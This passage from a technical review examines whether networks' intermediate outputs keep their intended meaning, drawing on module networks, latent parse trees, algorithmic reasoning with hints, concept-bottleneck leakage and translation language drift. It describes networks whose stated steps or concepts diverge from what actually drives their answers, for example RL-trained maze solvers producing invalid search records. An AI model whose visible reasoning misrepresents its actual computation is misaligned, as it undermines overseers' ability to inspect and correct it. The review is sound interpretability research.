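Subramanian and colleagues also tested a network that answers questions about short passages, from a dataset called DROP. Here a module outputs a probability for each word of the passage, and annotators marked the correct stretches of text, or spans, for every step of 215 questions. The score for a module is a loss:

I = −Σ_i log(total probability on the words of span i)

A lower loss is better. Suppose a football report mentions two touchdowns, and find[touchdown] should select both. With natural logarithms, a module that puts half of its probability on each has a loss of 1.39, the lowest possible. If it puts 0.98 on one and 0.01 on the other, the loss rises to 4.63, so missing a span is heavily penalised.

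| Training and modules | Answer F1 | Loss, all modules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No program labels, with a module that answers directly | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No program labels, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some program labels | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some program labels, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Some program labels, supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The program labels specify which modules to use for 4,000 of the training questions, but not what the modules should output. These labels alone did not make the outputs faithful. Adding supervision of module outputs cut the loss from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. The additional labels covered only the modules that pick out numbers and dates, and came from automatic rules instead of annotators. Yet the find module's loss also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6. This makes sense because the number and date modules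 take find's output as input, so their error signal passes back to it.

The module that answers directly replaces a whole program. Whenever the network uses it, the other modules receive no training, and the shared text encoder learns to do the reasoning by itself. Removing the direct-answer module improved the remaining modules' outputs but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points.

When a network lacks a module for one step, another module can end up performing that step. To identify the longest touchdown, the `find` module should select all touchdowns and a sorting module should choose the longest. Without a sorting module, `find` has to select the longest itself, and leaving out the others lowers the final loss. In one example, a network trained without a sorting module missed a two-yard touchdown.

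The measured effect of removing these modules is harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues write that faithfulness deteriorates to 8.4, which is worse than the supervised network's 6.5 but better than the 11.2 scored by the unsupervised network with all its modules. If the reduced network also had supervised outputs, then 6.5 is the right comparison, but they don't confirm this in the table or the text.

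### Do faithful modules generalise better?

If each module does its own job, a network should cope with new combinations of modules. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on text by training a network on questions about maxima and "greater than", then testing it on questions about minima and "less than", with correct programs provided. Supervising the module outputs raised the answer F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. A find module that selects every touchdown can be used to find either the longest or the shortest, but one that has learned to select the longest is useless for finding the shortest.

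The image experiments used three test splits: programs longer than those in training, programs with more filter steps, and programs with a combination of filter and with-relation that never appeared in training. More faithful networks did no better on these splits, and the least faithful one tended to do best. Its flexible counter may have relied so little on the other modules that rearranging them had little effect. Even in the best image network, the modules scored far below the upper bound, so these experiments don't test how a network with accurate modules would generalise.

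### Sentence trees learned from a final task

Some language networks build an explicit tree that shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases. In "I saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" belongs with "the man" if the man has the telescope, and with "saw the man" if the speaker used it to see him. The network follows the tree to combine word and phrase vectors into one vector for the whole sentence. Researchers hoped that a network trained only on a task that requires understanding sentences would learn a useful grammar.

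Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, tested two such networks, ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the learned trees with those linguists had drawn for the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They also trained each network five times and compared the trees from different runs. The table gives both kinds of agreement as F1 scores from 0 to 100, and the best run's task accuracy.

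| Source of the trees | Task accuracy | Agreement with linguists | Agreement between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained to parse | 68.1% | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| ST-Gumbel, final task only | 69.5% | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN, final task only | 67.3% | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Random trees | 68.0% | 21.3 | 32.6 |

ST-Gumbel did slightly better on the task than a network that combined words in the same way but learned to parse from correct trees. ST-Gumbel's trees matched the linguists' trees no better than random trees did. If it had learned a different but better grammar, separate runs should have produced similar trees, but their trees were only partly similar.

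RL-SPINN was consistent only because it nearly always joined the first two words of a sentence and then added the rest one at a time, in order, whatever the words were. This order makes the tree network roughly equivalent to an ordinary network that reads from left to right.

ST-Gumbel's trees had some regularities. The model joined the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, producing phrases such as "we briefly", compared with 50% in random trees. It also attached "not" and similar words to the next word in about two thirds of cases, which is sometimes right. Its trees were unusually shallow. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees help because each word passes through fewer steps before the output, which would make the trees useful for a reason unrelated to grammar.

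The results with random trees explain why the networks learned so little about grammar from the final task. One network scored 68.0% with random trees and 68.2% with trees from a conventional parser. This network first ran a layer over the sentence that added context to each word's vector, much like the contextual vectors in the module networks. Without that layer, the gap was larger, with 66.2% for random trees and 67.6% for the parser's trees. Once the word vectors contained context, the way the words were grouped apparently made almost no difference to the answer.

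### Learning an algorithm with and without its steps

A known algorithm provides an exact reference for every intermediate step. In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to execute textbook algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The standard benchmark, CLRS, covers 30 algorithms. The network represents each item as a node and applies the same processing layer once for each step of the algorithm. It typically trains on inputs of up to 16 items and is tested on inputs of 64.

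The benchmark also provides hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states. Bubble sort, for example, repeatedly compares two elements and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, so a hint gives the current order and the two elements to compare next. A network trained with hints has to predict them at every step as well as the final answer, which makes hints a form of intermediate supervision, while training without them is end to end.

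One might expect hints to help, since an algorithm works on inputs of any size. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, found the opposite for three types of network:

| Network type | Average score with hints | Average score without | Algorithms on which no hints was better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message passing between all nodes | 51.0% | 60.0% | 22 of 30 |
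| Pointer graph network | 52.3% | 57.0% | 20 of 30 |
| Graph attention network | 44.7% | 49.5% | 16 of 30 |

They also point out that the examples may not determine which algorithm the network should learn. Breadth-first search visits the nodes of a graph in order of their distance from the start, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. For each node, the network must output the node from which the search reached it. If the graph is a tree, with only one path between any two nodes, both algorithms give the same answers. Reasoning shortcuts involve the same ambiguity, but about the names of concepts instead of a whole procedure.

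Comparing training with and without hints is not entirely fair, because removing the hints often changes the network as well as the loss. In the usual design, the network's predicted hints feed into the next step, and removing the hints removes this channel. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, kept the channel without training its contents to match the hints. Their network beat a standard hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks. However, Hint-ReLIC, a more elaborate way of using hints that trains the network to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the current step, beat their network on 14 of the 17 tasks with results for both. Hints can therefore improve accuracy on larger inputs, but simply adding a loss for them often doesn't.

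### The same sorted list by another route

Bubble sort, insertion sort, quicksort and heapsort are the same task without hints, because they all produce the same sorted list. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova studied how a network trained without hints solves this task by comparing its answer after each step with its final answer, on lists of 64 elements. Nearly all of the final answer was in place after the first few steps. Insertion sort, by contrast, places one element at a time among those already sorted. The network had learned to process many elements in parallel, which suits a layer that updates all nodes at once.

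The hint-trained network worked more sequentially, but the element order it predicted at intermediate steps was poorly connected to its final answer. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may treat the hints as a separate task. As in the dog example, the network could produce the right intermediate output without using it.

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found a larger departure from the algorithm in a network trained with hints. They trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort with lists of 16 elements. The loss on the final answer fell quickly, but the loss on the hints hardly changed and the accuracy of the hint they tracked stayed low. They then applied the network's output decoder, normally used only on the last step, to every earlier step. The table shows how many of 64 lists were fully sorted by each step.

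| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's decoded answer is sorted | 5 | 13 | 32 | 52 | not stated |
| Insertion sort has finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For half of the lists, the network's representation already contained the sorted order at step 4, ten steps before insertion sort finished any list. The output decoder is a fixed readout, so the answer can't come from a powerful probe. As Mylonas and Spyropoulos note, the result doesn't show which procedure the network uses instead of insertion sort. Their loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, compared with up to 10,000 for Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, so longer training might have brought the network closer to the hints.

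In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compared learned networks with one whose weights they had set by hand to carry out breadth-first search or the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm exactly. Networks trained without hints scored 98.7% on breadth-first search and 90.1% on Bellman–Ford when tested on larger inputs. Networks trained with hints predicted the algorithm's states well only in the early steps. Their attention weights, which determine how nodes combine information from their neighbours, also resembled those of the exact network only at first. Across trained networks, accuracy on the final answer was not strongly related to how closely the steps followed the algorithm.

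Supervising every step can even encourage a shortcut if the training target is badly chosen. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes networks that decide whether one node of a graph can be reached from another, passing information only between neighbours at each step. When the training loss required the final answer after every step, the network was right about 65–70% of the time on 12-link paths after a single step, before information could have travelled that far. It must have relied on other features of the graph, and it later failed on longer paths even with many steps. Training for the final answer at every step rewards such shortcuts, whereas a hint supervises only what the algorithm would have computed by that step.

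### Making the network follow the steps

Networks can follow an algorithm exactly if their design limits them to a small set of states. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) allowed each node and link only a few possible states, such as "visited" and "not visited", and kept numbers such as distances in a separate channel. They trained these networks with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes. On six tasks, including breadth-first and depth-first search, the networks made no errors on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. Because there are few states, the researchers could also check every possible transition and confirm that the network follows the algorithm on a graph of any size.

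When they removed the hints, the same design no longer guaranteed the intended states. They tried this only on breadth-first search, the easiest case, and no network reached a perfect score. The best networks used their k states to mark how far each node was from the start, and stopped working properly beyond distance k. This is a sensible encoding for finding the answer, but it differs from the algorithm's, which needs only two node states and therefore has no maximum distance.

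Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort. It receives the result of each comparison between neighbouring elements and has labels for the state and value of every element at every step, but it sorted no list correctly until they added a label indicating when an element has reached its place and the next one should start. With this label, the network trained on lists of 16 elements and correctly sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 elements. It could already have worked out the missing signal from its inputs, but it did not learn to do so from the other labels.

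### Starting from the intended steps

Most of these networks had to discover the intended steps during training, but a network that already follows the steps can also stop following them. When Saldyt and Kambhampati further trained networks whose weights they had set by hand, some moved away from the correct solution, depending on the random order of the training examples. They expected this instability because hand-set weights are sparse and very different from learned ones.

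In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues instead trained language-model-style networks to solve mazes by first writing out the operations of A\*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, and then the path. A program replayed the operations and rejected the whole record if any was invalid. The researchers then trained the networks further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions but not valid records. The table gives each network's results on the type of maze it had trained on. The last two columns count only the mazes that the network solved.

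| Type of maze | Solved before | Solved after | Valid records before | Valid records after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without loops | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| With loops | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |

In mazes with loops, the network became much better at finding a path, but most of its records stopped being valid A\* searches. In mazes without loops, the records stayed almost perfect, although the reward didn't require them to be valid. One possible reason is that the reward strengthens whatever preceded a correct path, including an invalid record. Before reinforcement learning, about a fifth of the successful attempts on looped mazes already contained an invalid record, compared with 3% on loop-free mazes, so there were many more of them to reinforce.

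## Varying concept supervision in concept bottleneck models

The maze networks initially produced valid search records, but some stopped doing so once training scored only the final path. Concept bottleneck models allow a finer comparison because one weight in their loss sets the strength of intermediate supervision during training.

In these models, the head computes the final answer from the predicted concepts alone, such as the ten arthritis signs. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them:

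- Independent training fits the encoder g to the concept labels and fits the head f to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts come together only afterwards.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L_Y + λ · L_C, the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

At λ = 0, joint training is purely end to end. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, because the concept labels then determine the encoder almost completely.

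The table gives typical errors for the X-rays and error rates for the birds. For joint training, λ was 1 on the X-rays and 0.01 on the birds. The end-to-end network has no units assigned to concepts, so Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read concepts from it.

| Training | Arthritis grade | Arthritis signs | Bird species | Bird attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
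| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end (λ = 0) | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Much of the information about the arthritis signs was present even without concept labels. The probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. Judging by this table alone, joint training looks like the best choice because its concepts were accurate and it had the lowest task errors of the three bottleneck methods.

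When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted signs with their true values, the independent model had the lowest error, although its error had been slightly higher than the other models' before the replacement. Its head had learned from true values, while the other heads had learned from predictions. In a joint model trained on the X-rays with λ = 0.01, the same replacement slightly increased the error, apparently because the head had adapted to predicted values that no longer represented the signs they were labeled as.

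### One sign that predicts too much

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained knee X-ray models with only one of the ten signs at a time. One sign isn't enough to grade a knee well, so a model that relied only on that sign should have done badly. For comparison, they gave a separate head the sign's true value.

| Model | Error with one sign (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
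| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head given the true signs | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With a single number in the bottleneck, the best joint model did about as well as Koh and colleagues' end-to-end network. The true value of one sign can't explain this, so the number must also have carried other information about severity. This is called leakage, which occurs when a concept's representation contains information beyond the concept's true value. With all ten signs, the three training methods had almost the same error, so their final accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

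The paper contradicts itself about which models respond best to interventions. According to its text, independently trained models do, but according to a figure caption, jointly and sequentially trained models do. Both statements refer to the experiments by Koh and colleagues, whose results on both birds and X-rays support the text.

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences an output. With both independent and joint training, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not suit these models. The maps could also result from how the birds were labelled. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a network can predict leg colour by recognising the species without using the leg. The output would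 then match its labels but mean "a species that usually has black legs".

### How an accurate concept can leak

Suppose that when a bone spur is present, a model outputs a probability of 0.999 for "bone spur" if the arthritis is severe and 0.99 if it is mild. The designer counts anything above 0.5 as a spur, so the concept prediction is correct in both cases. But the head can use the difference to tell severe cases from mild ones.

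The concept loss hardly discourages this leakage. Lowering the probability from 0.999 to 0.99 raises the cross-entropy by only 0.013 bits, and a small λ shrinks that penalty. Many models pass logits, the raw scores from which they compute probabilities, to the head. These two probabilities correspond to logits of 6.9 and 4.6, which even a simple head can easily distinguish. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't rule out leakage.

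Leakage can also occur when the encoder never trains on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder to predict two concepts for handwritten digits, "is it a 4" and "is it a 5", using data with all 4s and 5s removed. The correct answer to both questions was therefore always no. They then froze the encoder and trained a head to predict from its two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. A head given the true concept labels could only have guessed, with 50% accuracy, but this head reached 69%.

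The encoder still gave each image slightly different probabilities, depending on where the image lay relative to the encoder's decision boundaries, and these differences preserved some of the structure of the data. The output for "is it a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. Rounding the outputs to yes or no would have removed this information, because a correct encoder would give every image the same two answers.

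Joint training can produce much stronger leakage when a concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the inputs came from three independent random numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two of them were positive. The model had concept labels for the signs of only two. If those two signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. If they differ, the answer depends on the third sign, and a guess is right half the time. Someone who knows the two true labels can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. (The paper's appendix puts the ceiling at about 83%, but its own classifier on the true labels scored 75%.)

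The true labels allow an AUC of 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Its two outputs predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, but each also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Even with an unlabelled third output meant to represent the missing concept, the two labelled outputs still predicted that concept with AUCs of almost 0.7. The new output predicted it with an average AUC of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs, which suggests that the output's meaning varied between runs. An AUC near zero would mean that the output encoded the concept in reverse, which a trainable head could use just as well.

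### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. Let ĉ_i be the model's representation of concept i, c_i its true value and y the correct final answer. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

It is positive when the representation says more about the answer than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage between concepts i and j is

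ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)·H(c_j)))

It is positive when two representations are more closely related than the two true concepts are. Averaging over concepts gives a score for the whole model.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single quantity for all concepts together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

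They estimate it by conditional probing for the final answer, with the true concepts as the baseline.

The two approaches can disagree, as the example of the two bits and the adder shows. The sum y = c1 + c2 has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and the true c1 provides 0.5 bits of information about it, or one third. The collapsed encoder puts the whole sum into z1, which then provides all 1.5 bits, so CTL_1 is two thirds. But the measure Makonnen and colleagues use is zero, because the true bits already determine the sum and no representation can add information about it. Their measure can detect leakage only when the true concepts don't fully determine the label.

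The swapped encoder, which puts c2 in z1 and c1 in z2, scores zero on all of these measures, even though the designer's reading of each bit is right only half the time. The measures compare amounts of information and don't test whether it is about the right concept, so they need to accompany concept accuracy.

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores on real networks by training two joint models on pictures of simple coloured solids, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both models predicted every concept and every final answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all predicted concepts with the true values, the first model still answered everything correctly, but the second was right only about a third of the time. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model.

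Across eight versions of five datasets, the concepts-task score's correlation with the accuracy lost in this way was between 0.49 and 0.84. For an older leakage measure, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older measure also gave positive values for models designed to have no leakage, while the new scores stayed close to zero.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly fell when they should have, but they depended on the type of probe. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, worked best. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although the true quantity cannot be negative. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, estimated leakage fell as λ rose.

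### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues also found less leakage at higher λ, but leakage levelled off above zero. Very high values caused problems. On one artificial dataset, only three of five models exceeded 90% task accuracy when λ was 10 or more, and on another dataset leakage increased again. More concept supervision therefore reduces leakage up to a point, but can't guarantee that a probability or logit carries information only about its concept.

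A second cause of leakage is a representation that can hold more information than the concept needs. Models that passed logits to the head leaked more than models that passed probabilities, even at their best values of λ. Concept embedding models have even more capacity because they represent each concept with vectors. Correcting a concept selects its "present" or "absent" vector, but these vectors vary from input to input and can contain much other information. On the bird dataset, removing up to 90% of the concepts left these models' task accuracy essentially unchanged. More concept supervision even increased the information each vector contained about the other concepts.

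Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concept labels. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts describes. If the model encodes information about spread in its "grade" output, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

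Finally, the head may be too simple. A head that only takes weighted sums can't compute an answer that depends on a combination of concepts, so joint training favours an encoder that does part of that computation. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons of this kind. The module networks without a sorting step had the same problem, since the find module took over the sorting.

### Removing leakage

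The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the head, and to train the two parts independently. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in such models. The head receives hard concepts in both training and use, so an intervention gives it the kind of input it was trained on. However, the head can no longer make up for missing concepts. According to Makonnen and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues responded in 2022 by adding separate yes-or-no outputs for the missing information and by predicting the concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones.

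Good task accuracy with hard concepts doesn't show that the concepts are relevant. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images, so each concept indicated only which side of a boundary an image was on. A model using 100 of these meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy from hard labels and 92% from soft predictions. The 78% comes from the true values of the concepts, so it isn't leakage. But a designer who saw only the accuracy might take it as evidence that the concepts explain the task.

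Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep soft representations but penalise extra information. They point out that the usual concept loss rewards z_j, the representation of concept j, for containing that concept, but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They therefore add the term

γ · Σ_j KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j))

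which is small when the concept alone is enough to predict its representation. In their version, the encoder adds random noise to its output, and q is centred on 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The penalty for a concept then comes down to half the squared distance between the encoder's output before noise and 3 or −3. In the bone spur example, it would pull severe and mild cases toward the same value, and the noise would obscure small remaining differences.

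To measure leakage, they tested how much the representation helped predict task-relevant properties that had no concept labels, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives this as a share of the uncertainty about those properties.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary model | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary model | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
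| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured solids) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. On the first two datasets, the chosen concepts provide little information about the answer, so almost all of the ordinary model's success depended on leakage. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult on varied data.

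A small amount of leakage can greatly increase accuracy. On Shapes3D, a weak penalty reduced leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still answered every question correctly. The leakage percentage therefore doesn't indicate how much the final answer depends on the leaked information.

Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error in models without the penalty. Corrections generally worked better with a weak or medium penalty than with other penalty settings or in two kinds of model with hard concepts. The methods differed little on the animal dataset, where leakage was low throughout.

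Adding the missing concepts addresses the cause directly. Parisini and colleagues advise designers to train several heads on the true concept labels before building the full model. If a simple head does badly and a flexible one does well, the simple head was the problem. If even a flexible head does badly, the concepts are probably incomplete. They conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based model when no further labels are available. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a diagnostic, because a large advantage of soft concepts over hard ones can be a sign that designers should look for better concepts.

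### The case for benign leakage

Against this advice, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are normally incomplete, because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need. With an incomplete set, a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. The paper therefore proposes accepting "benign" leakage, meaning leakage that doesn't interfere with the concepts.

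The definition splits each concept's representation Ĉ_i into a part C̄_i, which an intervention changes, and a residual R_i, which it leaves alone. With X for the input, Y for the answer and C for the true concepts, leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything in the input that helps predict the answer and that the concepts leave out.
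- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where −i means all concepts except i. What concept i contributes to the answer is in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, which is the task loss after every concept is set to its true value. Under idealised assumptions, including that interventions change only the concept parts, minimising this loss provably maximises sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and that using the true concept where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding the same information elsewhere.

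The main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird attributes. It compared a hybrid model, trained with the intervention loss, with an independently trained model that had only the 22 attributes. The hybrid model had 22 outputs for these attributes and 500 unlabelled outputs.

| Measure | Hybrid model | Independent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC on the attributes | 93.7% | 93.9% |

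The hybrid model also benefited more from interventions. Both heads were linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five outputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models with different random starts (4.5). Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.0. So the hybrid head seems to use the attributes much as the independent head does, even with 500 other outputs available.

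In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no concept loss. During training, the procedure overwrote 22 chosen units with the true attributes. After training, interventions on these units improved the predictions, and the units' own values predicted the attributes with an average AUC of 81%. The units partly acquired the intended meanings even though the labels entered training only through these replacements. This supports the idea that when the head learns to use a concept supplied in a certain place, training pushes the encoder to represent the concept there.

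Missing attributes probably explain only part of the difference in species accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also used a 22-attribute version of the bird dataset, on which a head given the true attributes identified 84% of the birds. If the two sets of attributes are similar, many of the independent model's mistakes come from wrongly predicted attributes, and the unlabelled outputs help compensate for these as well as for missing attributes.

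Espinosa Zarlenga points out that critics who say leakage makes models uninterpretable rarely define interpretability in a testable way. The hybrid model does well on the usual measures, concept accuracy and response to interventions. If the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage is less accurate and can't fully explain the right answer either.

But those measures may miss the critics' concern. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models can respond well to interventions despite severe leakage. Many of these models receive corrections during training. On two of five datasets, the vector that a correct intervention selects contained more information about the final answer than the alternative did, so a correction can improve the answer just by switching vectors, regardless of what the concept means. In the hybrid model, a user who inspects the 22 attributes still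 can't tell what the other 500 outputs contribute to a particular prediction.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

The intervention loss covers the case where someone corrects every concept, but a radiologist or birdwatcher would usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines these partial corrections.

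They prove that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. For example, suppose the correct answer is whether a bone spur is present, which is true of half the X-rays. The model's concept output is wrong in a random 5% of cases, and a residual output is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. The head reverses the concept whenever the residual is 1, so its answer is always right. If a radiologist corrects a wrong concept, the residual stays at 1, and the head reverses the corrected value. Correcting every mistake therefore raises the head's error rate from 0 to 5%, although both conditions for benign leakage hold.

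A real encoder is unlikely to do exactly this, because an encoder that could identify its own mistakes would reduce the concept loss by fixing them. But a head can learn to compensate for typical mistakes in subtler ways. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that no property of the representation alone can guarantee useful interventions, since they also depend on the head. The theorem confirms this but does not establish how well training with the intervention loss works in practice.

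To test that, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different sets of 50 attributes from the bird dataset and trained hybrid models on each. They then corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders, and recorded the average task loss after each step. They counted an order as harmful if the loss ever rose above its starting value.

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest rise along the way | Harmful orders |
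| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With an added loss for partial corrections | not stated | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either loss, correcting all 50 attributes increased the task loss by 0.0198 on average. Adding the intervention loss fixed this, but correcting only some attributes still hurt performance in most of the orders tested. The harm was also greater when the chosen attributes explained less of the task.

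The added loss penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

average of max(0, task loss after one more correction − task loss before it)

The training procedure samples different sets of earlier corrections. It also prevents this term from changing the concept predictions directly, so the head and the residual outputs have to adapt. All three kinds of model had a task accuracy of about 78%.

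The harm was smaller than the 91.2% suggests. On average, the largest rise along the way was about a quarter of the harm that correcting every concept caused in models without the intervention loss. These are averages over many pictures, so a small average rise can hide large errors on individual ones. Even with both losses, the model did slightly worse at some point in about half of the orders than it did with no corrections.

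## Text as the intermediate representation

The designer of a concept bottleneck model has to decide what each number will stand for, whereas English text already has a meaning from how people use the language. If a network's intermediate representation is an English sentence, anyone who reads English, or a language model trained on ordinary English, can serve as a fixed readout.

Training on the final answer preserves the meaning of words no better than the meaning of numbers. One part of a network could write "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the next part could learn to swap them back, just as a head can reverse a recoding of numbers. Researchers use the term "language drift" for the departure from ordinary usage during such training.

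### Translating French into German through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured language drift in a chain of two translation networks. A sender translates French into English, and a receiver translates that English into German. The researchers first trained each network separately on translated talks, so the intermediate text started out as ordinary English. They then trained the two together on French and German captions for about 30,000 photographs, and used the English captions for the same photographs only for evaluation.

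During joint training, the receiver learned from the correct German captions, while the sender was trained by reinforcement learning. The sender sampled English messages from its own output distribution, and training made messages with better-than-expected rewards more likely. The reward was log p(German | English), the log of the probability that the receiver assigned to the correct German caption given the English message. This reward did not measure whether the message was good English.

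The table gives BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and short phrases match a reference translation. The fluency and image rewards are explained below.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Sender fixed, only the receiver trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, German reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
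| With image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With fluency reward (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With fluency reward (Wikipedia) and image reward | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With fluency reward (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With fluency reward (captions) and image reward | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the German reward alone, the German score rose by about 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. Training only the receiver achieved about three quarters of the German improvement, so most of it didn't require drift.

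For a caption describing an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the sender's message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". The receiver still produced the German for "an older man", so "teaching" had apparently come to mean "man", but the receiver also changed the jacket to a shirt. In another run, the sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English version contains "child". No training text linked the two words, so "punk" must have acquired this meaning during joint training.

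The drift would probably have been worse without a limit on message length. Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French sentence because the sender otherwise tended to repeat the same word over and over.

### Why fluency does not secure meaning

To counter the drift, they added two terms to the sender's reward:

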